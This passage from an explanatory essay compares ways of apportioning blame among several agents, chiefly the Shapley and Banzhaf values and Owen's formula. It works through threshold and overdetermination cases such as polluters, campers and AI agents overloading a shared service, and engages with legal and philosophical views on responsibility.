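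With more agents it is easier to group the orders by who comes before agent *i*. If the set *S* comes before it, there are |S|! ways to arrange those agents and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones that come after, where |S| is the number of agents in *S*. The Shapley value is therefore

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other agents, including the empty one. For B in POND, only S = {A} contributes, with a weight of 1!·1!/3! = 1/6. For A, the sets {B} and {C} contribute 1/6 each and {B,C} contributes 1/3.

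POND and BRIDGE have the same shares because the sets of agents who could have prevented the harm in POND match the sets who could cause it in BRIDGE. The salmon would have lived if A had held back, or if B and C both had, and {A} and {B,C} are each enough to bring down the bridge. The Shapley value is the same whether we add agents until the harm occurs or remove them until it stops, so it gives the same shares in both cases, as it does in TWO FIRES and TWO KEYS. This also makes it less sensitive to the baseline in POND. When the baseline is the permitted 20 units instead of nothing, A's difference drops from 1 to 0, but the Shapley shares stay at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

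### Four axioms

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four requirements, or axioms. Ferey and Dehez give each of them a legal meaning:

- The shares add up to the whole harm. The victim receives full compensation and no more.
- Agents that add the same amount to every set of others have equal shares. Courts should treat equal participants equally.
- An agent that never adds harm to any set has a share of 0. Smith, speeding on a distant highway, pays nothing for the car on the mountain.
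- If a case combines two harms, an agent's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

The last axiom, additivity, is the least obvious. Ferey and Dehez defend it with the Restatement's rule that courts should divide a harm into parts where they can and apportion each part separately. In their example, three polluters destroy two fish farms. A or B alone would have destroyed the first, and B or C alone would have destroyed the second. If the farms are worth $60,000 and $100,000, A owes $30,000, B owes $80,000 and C owes $50,000. Under an additive rule, these amounts are the same whether a court hears the two farms' losses as one case or two.

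Additivity also makes the Shapley value the only division that satisfies all four axioms. If a harm occurs exactly when everyone in a certain group acts, like the flood in TWO KEYS, the other three axioms require the group's members to share it equally and everyone else to have 0. We can build any table of v(S) by adding and subtracting harms of this kind, and additivity lets us add and subtract the shares in the same way. POND is a harm that needs A and B, plus one that needs A and C, minus one that needs all three, since otherwise we would count the fish's deaths twice when all three firms pour. A's share is then 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B's is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

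These three pieces aren't separate events that a court could try one by one, so the fish farm example supports additivity only for harms that can be separated. Friedenberg and Halpern's three requirements lead to the same value without the additivity axiom.

### The Banzhaf value and degrees of causation

The Banzhaf value ignores the order of arrival and gives every set of other agents the same weight. With *n* agents there are 2^(n−1) such sets, so

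β_i = (1/2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)].

In POND, the two firms other than the one being assessed can form four sets. A is pivotal for three of them (every set except the empty one) and B only for {A}, so their Banzhaf values are 3/4 and 1/4. In SERVER, the other four agents can form 16 sets. Each agent is pivotal for the six sets that contain exactly two agents, so each has a value of 6/16, or 3/8. The normalised version divides each agent's value by the sum of all the agents' values.

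| Case | Shapley | Banzhaf | Banzhaf total | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWO FIRES | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 each |
| TWO KEYS | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 each |
| POND | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 | A 3/4, B 1/4, C 1/4 | 5/4 | A 3/5, B 1/5, C 1/5 |
| BRIDGE | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 | A 3/4, B 1/4, C 1/4 | 5/4 | A 3/5, B 1/5, C 1/5 |
| SERVER | 1/5 each | 3/8 each | 15/8 | 1/5 each |

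In *Degrees of Causation*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009) arrive at the normalised version from the NESS test. They accept that being necessary for one sufficient set doesn't come in degrees. Suppose a proposal needs 51 votes and passes with the support of two members, who have 35 and 20 votes. The proposal needed both of them, so neither was more of a cause in that case. But one agent can be necessary for more sets than another, and Braham and van Hees treat the number of these sets as the size of the agent's contribution. They divide this number by the total for all agents to get each agent's share of the cause.

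The usual form of the NESS test considers only minimal sufficient sets, and Braham and van Hees show that counting these gives strange results. In their example, a committee of five adopts a proposal if member 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favour. Member 1 belongs to only one minimal sufficient set, which contains nobody else, while each of the others belongs to three. Member 1's share would therefore be 1/13 and everyone else's 3/13, although member 1 can do alone anything the others can do together. Counting every set for which a member is pivotal gives member 1 a share of 11/23 and the others 3/23 each. The Shapley value gives member 1 an even larger share, 3/5, and the others 1/10 each.

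Braham and van Hees prefer the Banzhaf count because they reject additivity for causes. Combining two situations produces a new structure of causes, and they see no reason why an agent's contribution in the combined situation should follow from its contributions in the original two.

Braham and van Hees also address the problem that a merger can change the shares. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin in a river, and any one toxin would kill the fish, so each firm has a share of 1/3. If firm 1 takes over firm 3's dumping, the count gives firms 1 and 2 a share of 1/2 each, although the river contains the same toxins as before. They therefore treat each act of dumping as a separate player and add up the shares of each firm's acts, which gives 2/3 to firm 1 and 1/3 to firm 2.

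For different amounts of one substance, they divide every contribution into equal units. This resolves Green's asbestos puzzle, because the other 100 units count as 20 players of 5 units each, whether they came from 20 companies or from one. The small defendant is the 21st player, so its share is 1/21.

The drawback of this solution is that A's ability to bring down the bridge alone no longer adds to its share, because once every unit is interchangeable, the shares are proportional to quantity. The shares in BRIDGE become 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and those in POND become 5/11, 3/11, 3/11, wherever the threshold lies, as long as the total reaches it. The Shapley value of the units gives the same shares. So does the Aumann–Shapley value, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as a version for continuous quantities that adds up each contributor's effect as all the contributions grow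 in step.

Braham and van Hees don't offer their measure as a degree of blame. In one of their examples, a junior officer orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed instead, says nothing. The order and the silence were both necessary, so the measure gives the officers equal shares, but the senior officer had the authority to stop the execution and seems more responsible.

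### Owen's formula

The two values average the same marginal contributions with different weights. In 1972, the mathematician Guillermo Owen found a formula that explains where the weights come from and also covers the difference reward.

Let each of the other agents act with probability *p*, independently. Agent *i*'s expected marginal contribution is then

f_i(p) = Σ p^|S| (1 − p)^(n−1−|S|) × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

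When the harm is all or nothing, this is the probability that *i* is pivotal. An agent in SERVER is pivotal when exactly two of the other four send bursts. There are six such pairs, so the probability is 6p²(1−p)².

At p = 1 everyone else certainly acts, and f_i(1) is the difference reward, which is 0 in SERVER. At p = 1/2 every set of the others is equally likely, and f_i(1/2) is the Banzhaf value, 6/16 = 3/8. Owen proved that the average of f_i(p) over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value:

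φ_i = ∫₀¹ f_i(p) dp.

To see why, give every agent a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If *i* arrives at time *p*, each other agent has already arrived with probability *p*, and all orders of arrival are equally likely. The algebra takes one identity, which *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) uses to prove a more general version of the theorem:

∫₀¹ p^k (1−p)^(m−k) dp = k!(m−k)!/(m+1)!.

Setting k = |S| and m = n − 1 gives the Shapley weights. For SERVER, the integral is 6 × 2!2!/5! = 1/5.

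| Agent | Probability of being pivotal | p = 1 (difference) | p = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | Average over p (Shapley) | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either camper in TWO FIRES | 1 − p | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| Either operator in TWO KEYS | p | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.90 |
| A in POND | 1 − (1−p)² | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.99 |
| B or C in POND | p(1−p) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.09 |
| A in BRIDGE | 1 − p² | 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.19 |
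| B or C in BRIDGE | p(1−p) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.09 |
| Any agent in SERVER | 6p²(1−p)² | 0 | 3/8 | 1/5 | 0.05 |

The legal tests fit the same scheme. At *p* = 0 nobody else acts, so f_i(0) is 1 if the agent's act is sufficient alone and 0 otherwise. In all five cases, an agent passes the NESS test if f_i(*p*) is above 0 for values of *p* between 0 and 1. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(*k*+1), also fits. As *p* approaches 1, the probability of being pivotal in SERVER shrinks in proportion to (1−*p*)², because two other agents have to hold back. The exponent is *k*, so the degree of responsibility is 1/3.

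The choice between Banzhaf and Shapley seems to depend on what we assume about the other agents. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that giving each agent its own probability and averaging over all the combinations produces the Banzhaf version. This amounts to tossing a fair coin for each agent. The Shapley value assumes instead that all the agents share one unknown probability, so they tend to act together or hold back together. Averaged over that probability, the number of other agents in SERVER that send bursts is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. With coin tosses, exactly 2 of them send bursts more than a third of the time, so the Banzhaf value is higher.

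### Expected contribution

Neither assumption necessarily matches how the agents behave. If we know from logs that each agent in SERVER sends bursts 90% of the time, independently of the others, we can put p = 0.9 into the formula, which gives an agent that sends bursts an expected contribution of about 0.05. If some agents send bursts more often than others, we can give each agent its own probability.

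An agent's expected contribution depends on whether the agents act independently as well as on how often each sends bursts. Suppose a shared schedule makes all five agents send bursts together 90% of the time and keep a steady pace otherwise. Each agent still sends bursts 90% of the time, but the number of others doing so is always zero or four, never exactly two, so every agent's expected contribution is 0.

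Expected contributions need not add up to the expected harm. Suppose we count an agent's contribution only when it sends bursts. If each agent sends bursts 90% of the time, the service fails about 99% of the time, but the five contributions total about 0.22. If each does so 30% of the time, the service fails only 16% of the time, but the contributions total about 0.40.

The case for using this measure anyway comes from moral philosophy. Consequentialists hold that only the results of an act matter, which makes it hard for them to condemn buying a factory-farmed chicken if no single purchase changes how many chickens suffer. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers that a small chance of causing a large harm is reason enough to condemn the purchase. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. A buyer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for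 25 chickens, so the expected effect of one purchase is one more chicken ordered. The same holds for orders of any size, as long as each order roughly matches the number of sales that triggers it.

Kagan then corrects one detail, noting that a purchase can trigger an order without making a difference to it. If 67 people buy a chicken that day, the butcher orders two crates, the same as with 66 buyers. So nobody makes a difference, not even the buyer of the fiftieth chicken, whose purchase triggered the second order. If exactly 50 people buy one, all 50 make a difference. The difference reward in SERVER behaves the same way when a fourth agent joins the first three. Kagan thinks buyers who don't know how many others there will be should treat every remainder when the total is divided by 25 as equally likely, which brings the chance of making a difference back to 1 in 25.

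The argument requires a point at which something changes, but some harms seem to grow too gradually to have one. Kagan considers a torture machine with a thousand switches, each raising the current too little for the victim to notice. If we ask at every setting whether the victim is in pain, the answer is no at the start and yes at the end, so it must change somewhere. Kagan concludes that this case has a trigger too.

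If a buyer knew that exactly 66 others would buy a chicken, the buyer's expected effect would be zero, and Kagan accepts that consequentialists could not object to the purchase. Kagan also rejects the idea of preserving the objection by assigning each of *n* participants 1/n of the result. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Under equal shares, each person gets credit for five lives, which would justify joining as an unneeded fifth rather than saving someone else who will otherwise die. The Shapley value gives the same equal shares whenever the participants are interchangeable, so Kagan's argument against equal shares applies to it too, at least as a guide to what to do next.

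Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that the chance of triggering the harm can be far smaller than Kagan assumes. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, a buyer would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts. But sales have never come close to 18,001, so the real chance is much lower and the expected effect is close to zero. Budolfson thinks that waste and slack create similar buffers in the supply chains for meat. The chance of triggering the harm therefore depends less on the number of other people than on how far their total is likely to be from the threshold.

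The two sides disagree about probabilities, and Owen's formula shows how much depends on them. If every number of other bursts from 0 to 4 is equally likely, an agent in SERVER has a 1 in 5 chance of being pivotal, which is its Shapley value. In a service five times as large, with 25 agents and a limit that 15 of them would reach, each agent's Shapley value is 1/25. But if each agent sends bursts 90% of the time, its chance of being pivotal is only about 1 in 22,000, because the total is nearly always well over the limit. Budolfson's argument therefore also counts against reading a Shapley value as the expected effect of an act.

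Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, agree with Budolfson that thresholds don't guarantee a chance of 1/n, but they think Kagan was right about chickens. They cite an estimate that production rises by about 0.76 chickens for each extra chicken bought. A million extra purchases would then add about 760,000 chickens. That total is the sum of the effects of each successive purchase, so those effects can't all be close to zero. Unless a buyer has reason to think their own purchase is much less effective than the rest, its expected effect should be somewhere near 0.76 chickens.

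That reasoning is persuasive for a shopper who knows nothing special about the shop, but it is less useful for AI agents on a service whose operator keeps logs. In SERVER, going from no bursts to five also adds a total harm of 1, an average of 1/5 per agent. But if the logs show that four agents nearly always send bursts, the fifth has reason to think its own effect is far below average.

Richard Chappell's blog post *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) replies to Budolfson differently. If a buffer is too large to overcome even when everyone who might change their behaviour does so, then the group can't make a difference either. The puzzle remains only where the group could succeed but each member's chance of making a difference is still tiny, and in those cases measuring the group's effect is more informative.

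Expected contribution measures risk, which is its main limitation for assigning blame. An agent that sends bursts at p = 0.9 has an expected contribution of about 0.05 whether or not the service then fails. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is also an average, but it assigns some blame for overdetermined outcomes. The agent that thought none, two or four others equally likely had a degree of blame of 4/9 but an expected contribution of only 1/3. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness is closer to expected contribution, apart from its allowance for costs, which is why it was near zero for the hundred fishermen.

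### Responsibility when the outcome is uncertain

In the five cases, who acted determines whether the harm occurs. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to agents whose actions only change the probability of harm. In its model, a concurrent stochastic game, all the agents act at the same time, and their actions determine the probability of each possible next state. A strategy specifies how likely an agent is to choose each action in each state. To find *v*(*S*), Mu and Najib keep the strategies of the agents in *S* as they were and let everyone else do whatever makes the harm least likely. The usual Shapley formula then gives each agent's degree of responsibility.

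Their example has two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and car 2 fails with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops. In fact neither brakes, so v({1,2}) = 1. If only car 2 had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.6, so v({1}) = 0.6. Likewise v({2}) = 0.2, and if both had braked it would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The degrees of responsibility are

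- car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

Car 1 has the larger degree because it had the better chance of stopping. The total is 0.88 rather than 1 because there would have been a 0.12 probability of a crash whatever the cars did. Mu and Najib prove that the degrees always add up to this avoidable part, that agents with equal contributions have equal degrees, and that an agent that never changes the probability has a degree of 0. They also state that widening an outcome never lowers an agent's degree if the wider outcome is avoidable, but TWO KEYS is a counterexample. Operator A has a degree of 1/2 for the outcome "both keys turned" and 0 for the wider outcome "B's key turned".

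Using the best possible prevention as the baseline again mixes what agents did with what they could have prevented. In TWO FIRES, camper A might have been able to put out both fires, while B could have controlled only B's own. Then v({B}) = 0, so A's degree is 1 and B's is 0.

Mu and Najib also define a formal language for statements such as "agent 1's responsibility for a crash is at most 0.3". They prove that a computer can check such statements in polynomial space, meaning that the memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They give the same bound for finding strategies where no agent would gain by changing only its own, when each agent weighs its reward against its responsibility and the outcome is to reach or avoid certain states. The calculation can still be slow, because their algorithm for the degree of responsibility goes through every set of other agents.

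### The cost of exact values, and sampling

With *n* agents there are 2^n values of v(S). That is 32 for SERVER, about a million for 20 agents and about a billion for 30. Each value may require a new simulation.

Some special cases are much easier. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number that act matters. If each cause would independently produce the outcome with its own probability, *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) finds all the shares in a number of steps that grows with n². In TWO FIRES, the simplest example, if A's fire were certain to burn the house and B's had a 1/2 chance, A's share would be 3/4 and B's would be 1/4.

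In other cases we can estimate the values by sampling. *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes a simple method based on Owen's formula. We draw *p* at random between 0 and 1, include each of the other agents with probability *p*, and record what agent *i* adds to the resulting set. The average over many draws approaches the Shapley value. Keeping *p* at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, and replaying the others' recorded behaviour gives the expected contribution. For an agent in SERVER, a thousand draws give an estimate of 0.2 with a typical error of about 0.013. Small shares need more draws. If a thousand interchangeable agents each have a share of 0.001, a thousand draws leave a typical error as large as the share.

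Even sampling can take too much compute when every draw means running a team of language models again. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training teams in which a planner hands out tasks to workers. SHARP starts from the Shapley formula but treats the full calculation as intractable, so it uses a difference reward: the team's score minus the score with that worker masked out of the record. This reward is one of three parts of the training signal. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best rival method. But if two workers report the same wrong fact and either report alone would have spoiled the answer, both get a credit of 0, whereas the Shapley value would assign each of them half of the failure.

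## Whether the Shapley division is arbitrary

The four axioms leave no other way to divide a failure between two such workers. But they apply only after somebody has decided who the agents are and what each would otherwise have done, and has accepted that the shares must add up to the whole. Changing one of these decisions can change the shares completely. The formula also leaves out some facts that people care about when they assign blame, such as which act came first.

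### Fires, keys and duality

TWO FIRES and TWO KEYS have the same Shapley shares, and so do POND and BRIDGE. To prove that this is no coincidence, define the dual of a case as

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S).

The dual assigns to each set of agents *S* the harm they would have prevented if they had all taken the baseline action. In TWO FIRES, the harm is prevented if and only if both campers are careful, so its dual has the same table as TWO KEYS. The dual of POND is BRIDGE. SERVER is its own dual because removing any three agents saves the service and removing fewer does not.

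A case and its dual always have the same Shapley values. Take any order of arrival, and let *P* be the agents before agent *i* and *F* the agents after it. In the dual, *i* adds

v*(P with i) − v*(P) = v(N without P) − v(N without P and i) = v(F with i) − v(F).

That is what *i* adds in the original case when everyone arrives in the opposite order, with *F* first. Every order has one opposite, and the Shapley value weights all orders equally, so *i*'s average contribution is the same in both cases. If *i* comes last, *F* is empty, and by the equation *i* is necessary in the dual exactly when it is sufficient in the original. The Shapley value therefore doesn't distinguish a necessary act from a sufficient one.

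*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (2026) treats this property as an axiom for measures of voting power. A voter's power should be the same whether we look at the groups that can pass a proposal or the groups that can block one. That makes sense for power, since a voter may want to do either, but it is less obviously right for blame. Either operator alone could have stopped the flood, while neither camper alone could have saved the house, and some people will think this makes the operators more to blame.

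For two interchangeable agents, any rule that treats equals equally and divides the whole harm must give them half each, whatever the structure, so the complaint is really about dividing the whole. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover POND and BRIDGE, where a rule could give firm A and the person who left the heaviest weight different shares and still meet both requirements. An investigator can at least report the missing information next to the share, using Owen's formula to give the chance that an agent is pivotal when nobody else acts and when everybody else does. These chances are 0 and 1 for A in POND, and 1 and 0 for A in BRIDGE.

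### Who counts as an agent

Suppose one operator, X, runs three of the five agents in SERVER, while Y and Z run one each. If we divide the harm among the agents and add up each operator's shares, X has 3/5 and Y and Z have 1/5 each. If we instead treat the operators as the players, X has a share of 1 and Y and Z have 0, because X's three agents are enough to bring the service down and the other two are not.

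Splitting an agent has the opposite effect to the merger between polluters that Braham and van Hees discuss. If camper A in TWO FIRES turns out to be two people who each let a fire escape that was sufficient for the harm, B's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3, though B did nothing different.

An agent can sometimes reduce its own blame by splitting. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) gives a voting example that applies equally well to pollution. Two firms each pour 5 units into a pond where the fish die at 6, so each has 1/2 of the blame. The second firm then splits into five subsidiaries that pour 1 unit each. Now the first firm brings the total to 6 or more in every order except those where it comes first, so its share is 5/6. The subsidiaries together have 1/6, a third of their parent's share, though they pour the same 5 units.

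No adjustment removes the problem entirely. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) deals with payments to people who supply data, who may be tempted to split into several identities to receive more. It proves that no rule can give every submitted identity its exact Shapley value and guarantee that nobody gains by splitting. This holds even if the value is always 0 or 1 and adding an identity never lowers it, as in our five cases.

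The Banzhaf value does better in one respect, because merging two players into one leaves their combined value unchanged. Ehud Lehrer used this property to characterise the value, as *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) notes. If two campers replace A in TWO FIRES, each of the three players is pivotal only if neither of the others acts, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The two who replace A still total 1/2, but B drops from 1/2 to 1/4. The property also covers only one merger of two players at a time. In SERVER, X's three agents have 3/8 each, or 9/8 in total, but X as a single player has 1.

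The most sensible approach is probably to count each separate decision-maker as one player. If X sends a single instruction to all three agents, nobody had the option of restraining just one, so X should be the player. If the agents decide for themselves when to send requests, they should be separate players. This leaves hard cases, such as five agents that belong to different operators but run the same model and so tend to make the same choice.

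We also have to decide whether to count things that aren't agents as players. Suppose the fires in TWO FIRES could spread only because the forest was dry, and we count the drought as a third player. The harm then requires the drought and at least one camper, which is the structure of POND. The drought's share is 2/3, and each camper's share drops from 1/2 to 1/6. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, uses a different measure of causal contribution and accepts that it also depends on which causes we consider. A driver's drunkenness might contribute 0.6 to a crash if the only other cause we consider is a rainstorm, and much less if we add the design of the tyres and the slope of the road. A court avoids this by holding the weather fixed and dividing the loss among the people it could order to pay. That is reasonable for compensation, but it means a camper's 1/2 is a share of what the campers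 did, given the drought.

### What each agent would otherwise have done

Giving every firm in POND a permit for 20 units does not change the Shapley shares, but unequal permits can reverse them. Suppose A, the oldest firm, may pour 40 units, while B and C may pour 10 each. If all three obey, the pond receives 60 units and the salmon live. If only A exceeds its permit, the total is 50 + 10 + 10 = 70 and the salmon still live. If only B or only C does, the total is 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 and the salmon die.

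| Baseline in POND | Minimal sufficient sets | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour nothing | {A,B}, {A,C} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Permits for 20 units each | {A}, {B,C} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Permits for 40, 10 and 10 units | {B}, {C} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A poured the most and broke its permit, but it owes nothing because its extra 10 units never determine whether the fish die. An ecologist tracing the source of the poison would use the first row. A court that compensates people for wrongs would use the permits, and might first ask whether A's permit was fair. Each has a reason for choosing its baseline, so the choice is arbitrary only if nobody states what the shares are for.

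For AI agents, the baseline may be a better way of doing the job. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) studies simulated agents that handle payment problems while messages between financial systems go missing or arrive late. Sharma compares each agent with the best policy that uses no privileged information, and splits the agent's loss into three parts: the effect of the faulty messages, the effect of the agent doing worse than that policy, and what the policy would have lost anyway. The agents, which were fixed programs, not language models, beat the policy in 6.9% of episodes, by as much as $1,442.60, which made the agent's part negative. Faults can also help an agent by accident, so a fault's Shapley value can be negative too. Sharma therefore calls these values "signed allocations" instead of shares.

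### Using the real order

The Shapley value gives every order of arrival the same weight, even when we know who acted first. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, relax this. They want to explain the predictions of machine learning models, so their players are the features that a model uses, such as a person's age or education. They drop the axiom that equal contributors have equal shares and let the user choose a weight for each order:

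φ_i = Σ w(order) × [what i adds in that order],

where the weights add up to 1. The shares still sum to the whole. The user can count only orders in which causes come before their effects, which favours root causes, or only orders in which they come after, which favours immediate causes.

The difference can be large. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value. When they put age, sex, race and native country before features such as education and marital status, sex had the largest value, because it helps predict many of the later features. *Beyond Shapley* (2026), which seeks faster ways to compute these values, is similarly motivated by the concern that ordinary Shapley values may fail to distinguish closely correlated features.

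For overdetermined and threshold harms, though, a fixed order gives strange results. Suppose A acts before B. In TWO FIRES, A's fire is enough on its own, so A has a share of 1 and B has 0. In TWO KEYS, A's key does nothing until B turns the other one, so A has 0 and B has 1. A method meant to favour the earlier cause therefore assigns all the blame to the later one whenever the harm needs both.

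Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, warned about this. In one example, they divide credit for the product X₁·X₂ of two independent random numbers that each average zero. Knowing X₁ alone doesn't change the expected product, so if X₁ comes first, X₂ gets all the credit, although both contribute equally. With (2X₁ + 2X₂)² instead, X₂ gets three times as much as X₁. They conclude that the method isn't always reliable for finding root causes. They prove that it works better in additive models, which add up a separate term for each variable, but that is little help here because the equation for TWO KEYS is also a product, H = A × B.

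*cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that asymmetric values also behave inconsistently in some cases where a third variable lies between two others. The user has to know the causal order too, and must supply at least part of it to *shapr* (2025), a software package that calculates these values.

A known order is better used to find out which acts had any effect. Suppose A pours its 50 units into the pond on Monday, B pours 30 on Tuesday and C pours 30 on Wednesday, and the fish die as soon as the total reaches 75. They die on Tuesday. C's chemicals arrive after the fish are dead, so we can leave C out, as Du and Chen's system does with commands whose effects never arrived. A and B then form a case like TWO KEYS, and each has a share of 1/2. Putting all the weight on the actual order would instead assign the whole harm to B and none to A, even though A poured most of the poison that killed the fish.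 If the firms' chemicals had mixed before reaching any fish, we could learn nothing about the deaths from the dates, and averaging over all the orders would be reasonable.

### Estimating what nobody observed

An incident in SERVER reveals only v(N), one of the 32 values of v(S). The others are easy to work out because they all follow from the service's limit, which an engineer can test. Working out such values is much harder when people react differently to the same causes.

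*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In its data, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. We can't observe what would have happened to this worker without one of the exposures, but we can list the possibilities and divide responsibility in each.

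| Type of worker | Proportion of cancer cases with both exposures | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both exposures, as in TWO KEYS | 66.74–78.94% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either exposure is enough, as in TWO FIRES | 0–12.20% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only smoking matters | 6.21–18.40% | 1 | 0 |
| Only asbestos matters | 0–12.20% | 0 | 1 |
| Gets cancer anyway | 2.66% | 0 | 0 |

The data give only ranges for most of the proportions, but the average shares are exact: 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for neither. Suppose the proportion of workers who need both exposures is one percentage point higher than we thought. To keep the four risks the same, the "either is enough" group must also be one point larger, and the smoking-only and asbestos-only groups must each be one point smaller. Smoking gains half a point from each of the first two groups and loses a whole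 point from the smoking-only group, so its average share doesn't change.

This result depends on three conditions:

- No confounding. People with different exposures must not differ in other ways that affect their risk, apart from differences that the analysis takes into account.
- Monotonicity. Neither exposure ever prevents cancer in anyone.
- Balance. An exposure's shares in the first two rows of the table must add up to the same total as its shares in the next two.

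If the first two conditions hold but the third fails, the data give only bounds. Under a rule that assigns more responsibility to the workplace, Luo and colleagues find that asbestos's share is between 56.19% and 57.41%. Under a rule that assigns more to smoking, smoking's share is between 61.15% and 62.37%. A third rule, which assigns more to the worker's own vulnerability, satisfies the balance condition and gives smoking 32.55% and asbestos 30.07%. In this example, the unobserved outcomes change the answer by little more than one percentage point, while the choice of rule changes smoking's share by almost 30. Luo and colleagues don't try to settle which rule is right.

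The exact shares of 51.77% and 45.57% are also Shapley values. If we put the four risks in place of v(S), the average of what smoking adds in the two possible orders is

½(0.95 − 0.12) + ½(4.51 − 0.67) = 2.335,

and 2.335/4.51 is 51.77%. Treating fires and keys alike, which looked like a weakness, is what makes this calculation possible. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does distinguish them, and its average for smoking could be anywhere from about 85% to 91% with the same data. Additivity extends the result to more than two causes, since the average of many people's Shapley values is the Shapley value of their average risks. But we would then need an unconfounded risk for every combination of causes. Records from a shared service might not provide this if, for example, agents tend to send bursts when the service is already busy.

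An average also may not hold for a particular person. If this worker belonged to the smoking-only group, smoking's share would be 100%, and we couldn't tell that from the four risks.

### Is there a whole to divide?

The axiom that shares add up to the harm treats responsibility like a pie, where one person's slice gets smaller as more people join. Zimmerman rejected this picture. Suppose camper A's fire burns down the house by itself, so A's share is 1. A second sufficient fire reduces this to 1/2, and eight more would reduce it to 1/10. A's carelessness and the fire's path to the house are the same each time. If A's responsibility depends only on A, the house and the connection between them, the other campers' fires shouldn't reduce it.

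Critics of the pie can measure contributions using Kaiserman's account of causation, which likens causing something to surrounding a tree. Two people who join hands around a tree together surround it once, and the one with longer arms contributes more. Two complete fences surround it twice, and neither makes the other less complete. In the same way, two keys together cause the flood once, while two fires, each sufficient, cause the burning twice.

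A cause's contribution is the probability of the harm given that cause, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes that worked together. Contributions therefore add up to 1 within each causing, but not across several. Kaiserman applies this to a committee where each member is equally likely to vote either way. If we likewise assume every agent in our cases had a 1/2 chance of acting, each minimal sufficient set counts as one causing.

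| Case | Contributions to each causing |
|---|---|
| TWO FIRES | A 1 to one, B 1 to the other |
| TWO KEYS | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| POND | A 3/5 and B 2/5 to one, A 3/5 and C 2/5 to the other |
| BRIDGE | A 1 to one, B 1/2 and C 1/2 to the other |
| SERVER | 1/3 from each of three agents, in ten causings |

Unlike the Shapley value, this measure distinguishes POND from BRIDGE. However, it can give one person two different contributions to the same outcome. In Kaiserman's committee, the chair has two votes, the other three members have one each, and three votes are enough. All four vote against replacing old equipment, which later injures an employee. An ordinary member contributes about 0.42 to the causing by that member and the chair, but 1/3 to the causing by the three ordinary members. We would need another rule to turn these numbers into one payment. The Shapley value gives each person a single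 share, 1/2 for the chair and 1/6 for each of the others.

People who think carefully about the two simplest cases have reached every possible combination of answers.

| | Each camper in TWO FIRES | Each operator in TWO KEYS |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kaiserman | 1 | 1/2 |
| Zimmerman | 1 | 1 |

These views are not all about the same thing, since Zimmerman is concerned with moral responsibility and Kaiserman with causal contribution. Their disagreement still makes it hard to believe that everyone is estimating the same quantity with different degrees of accuracy.

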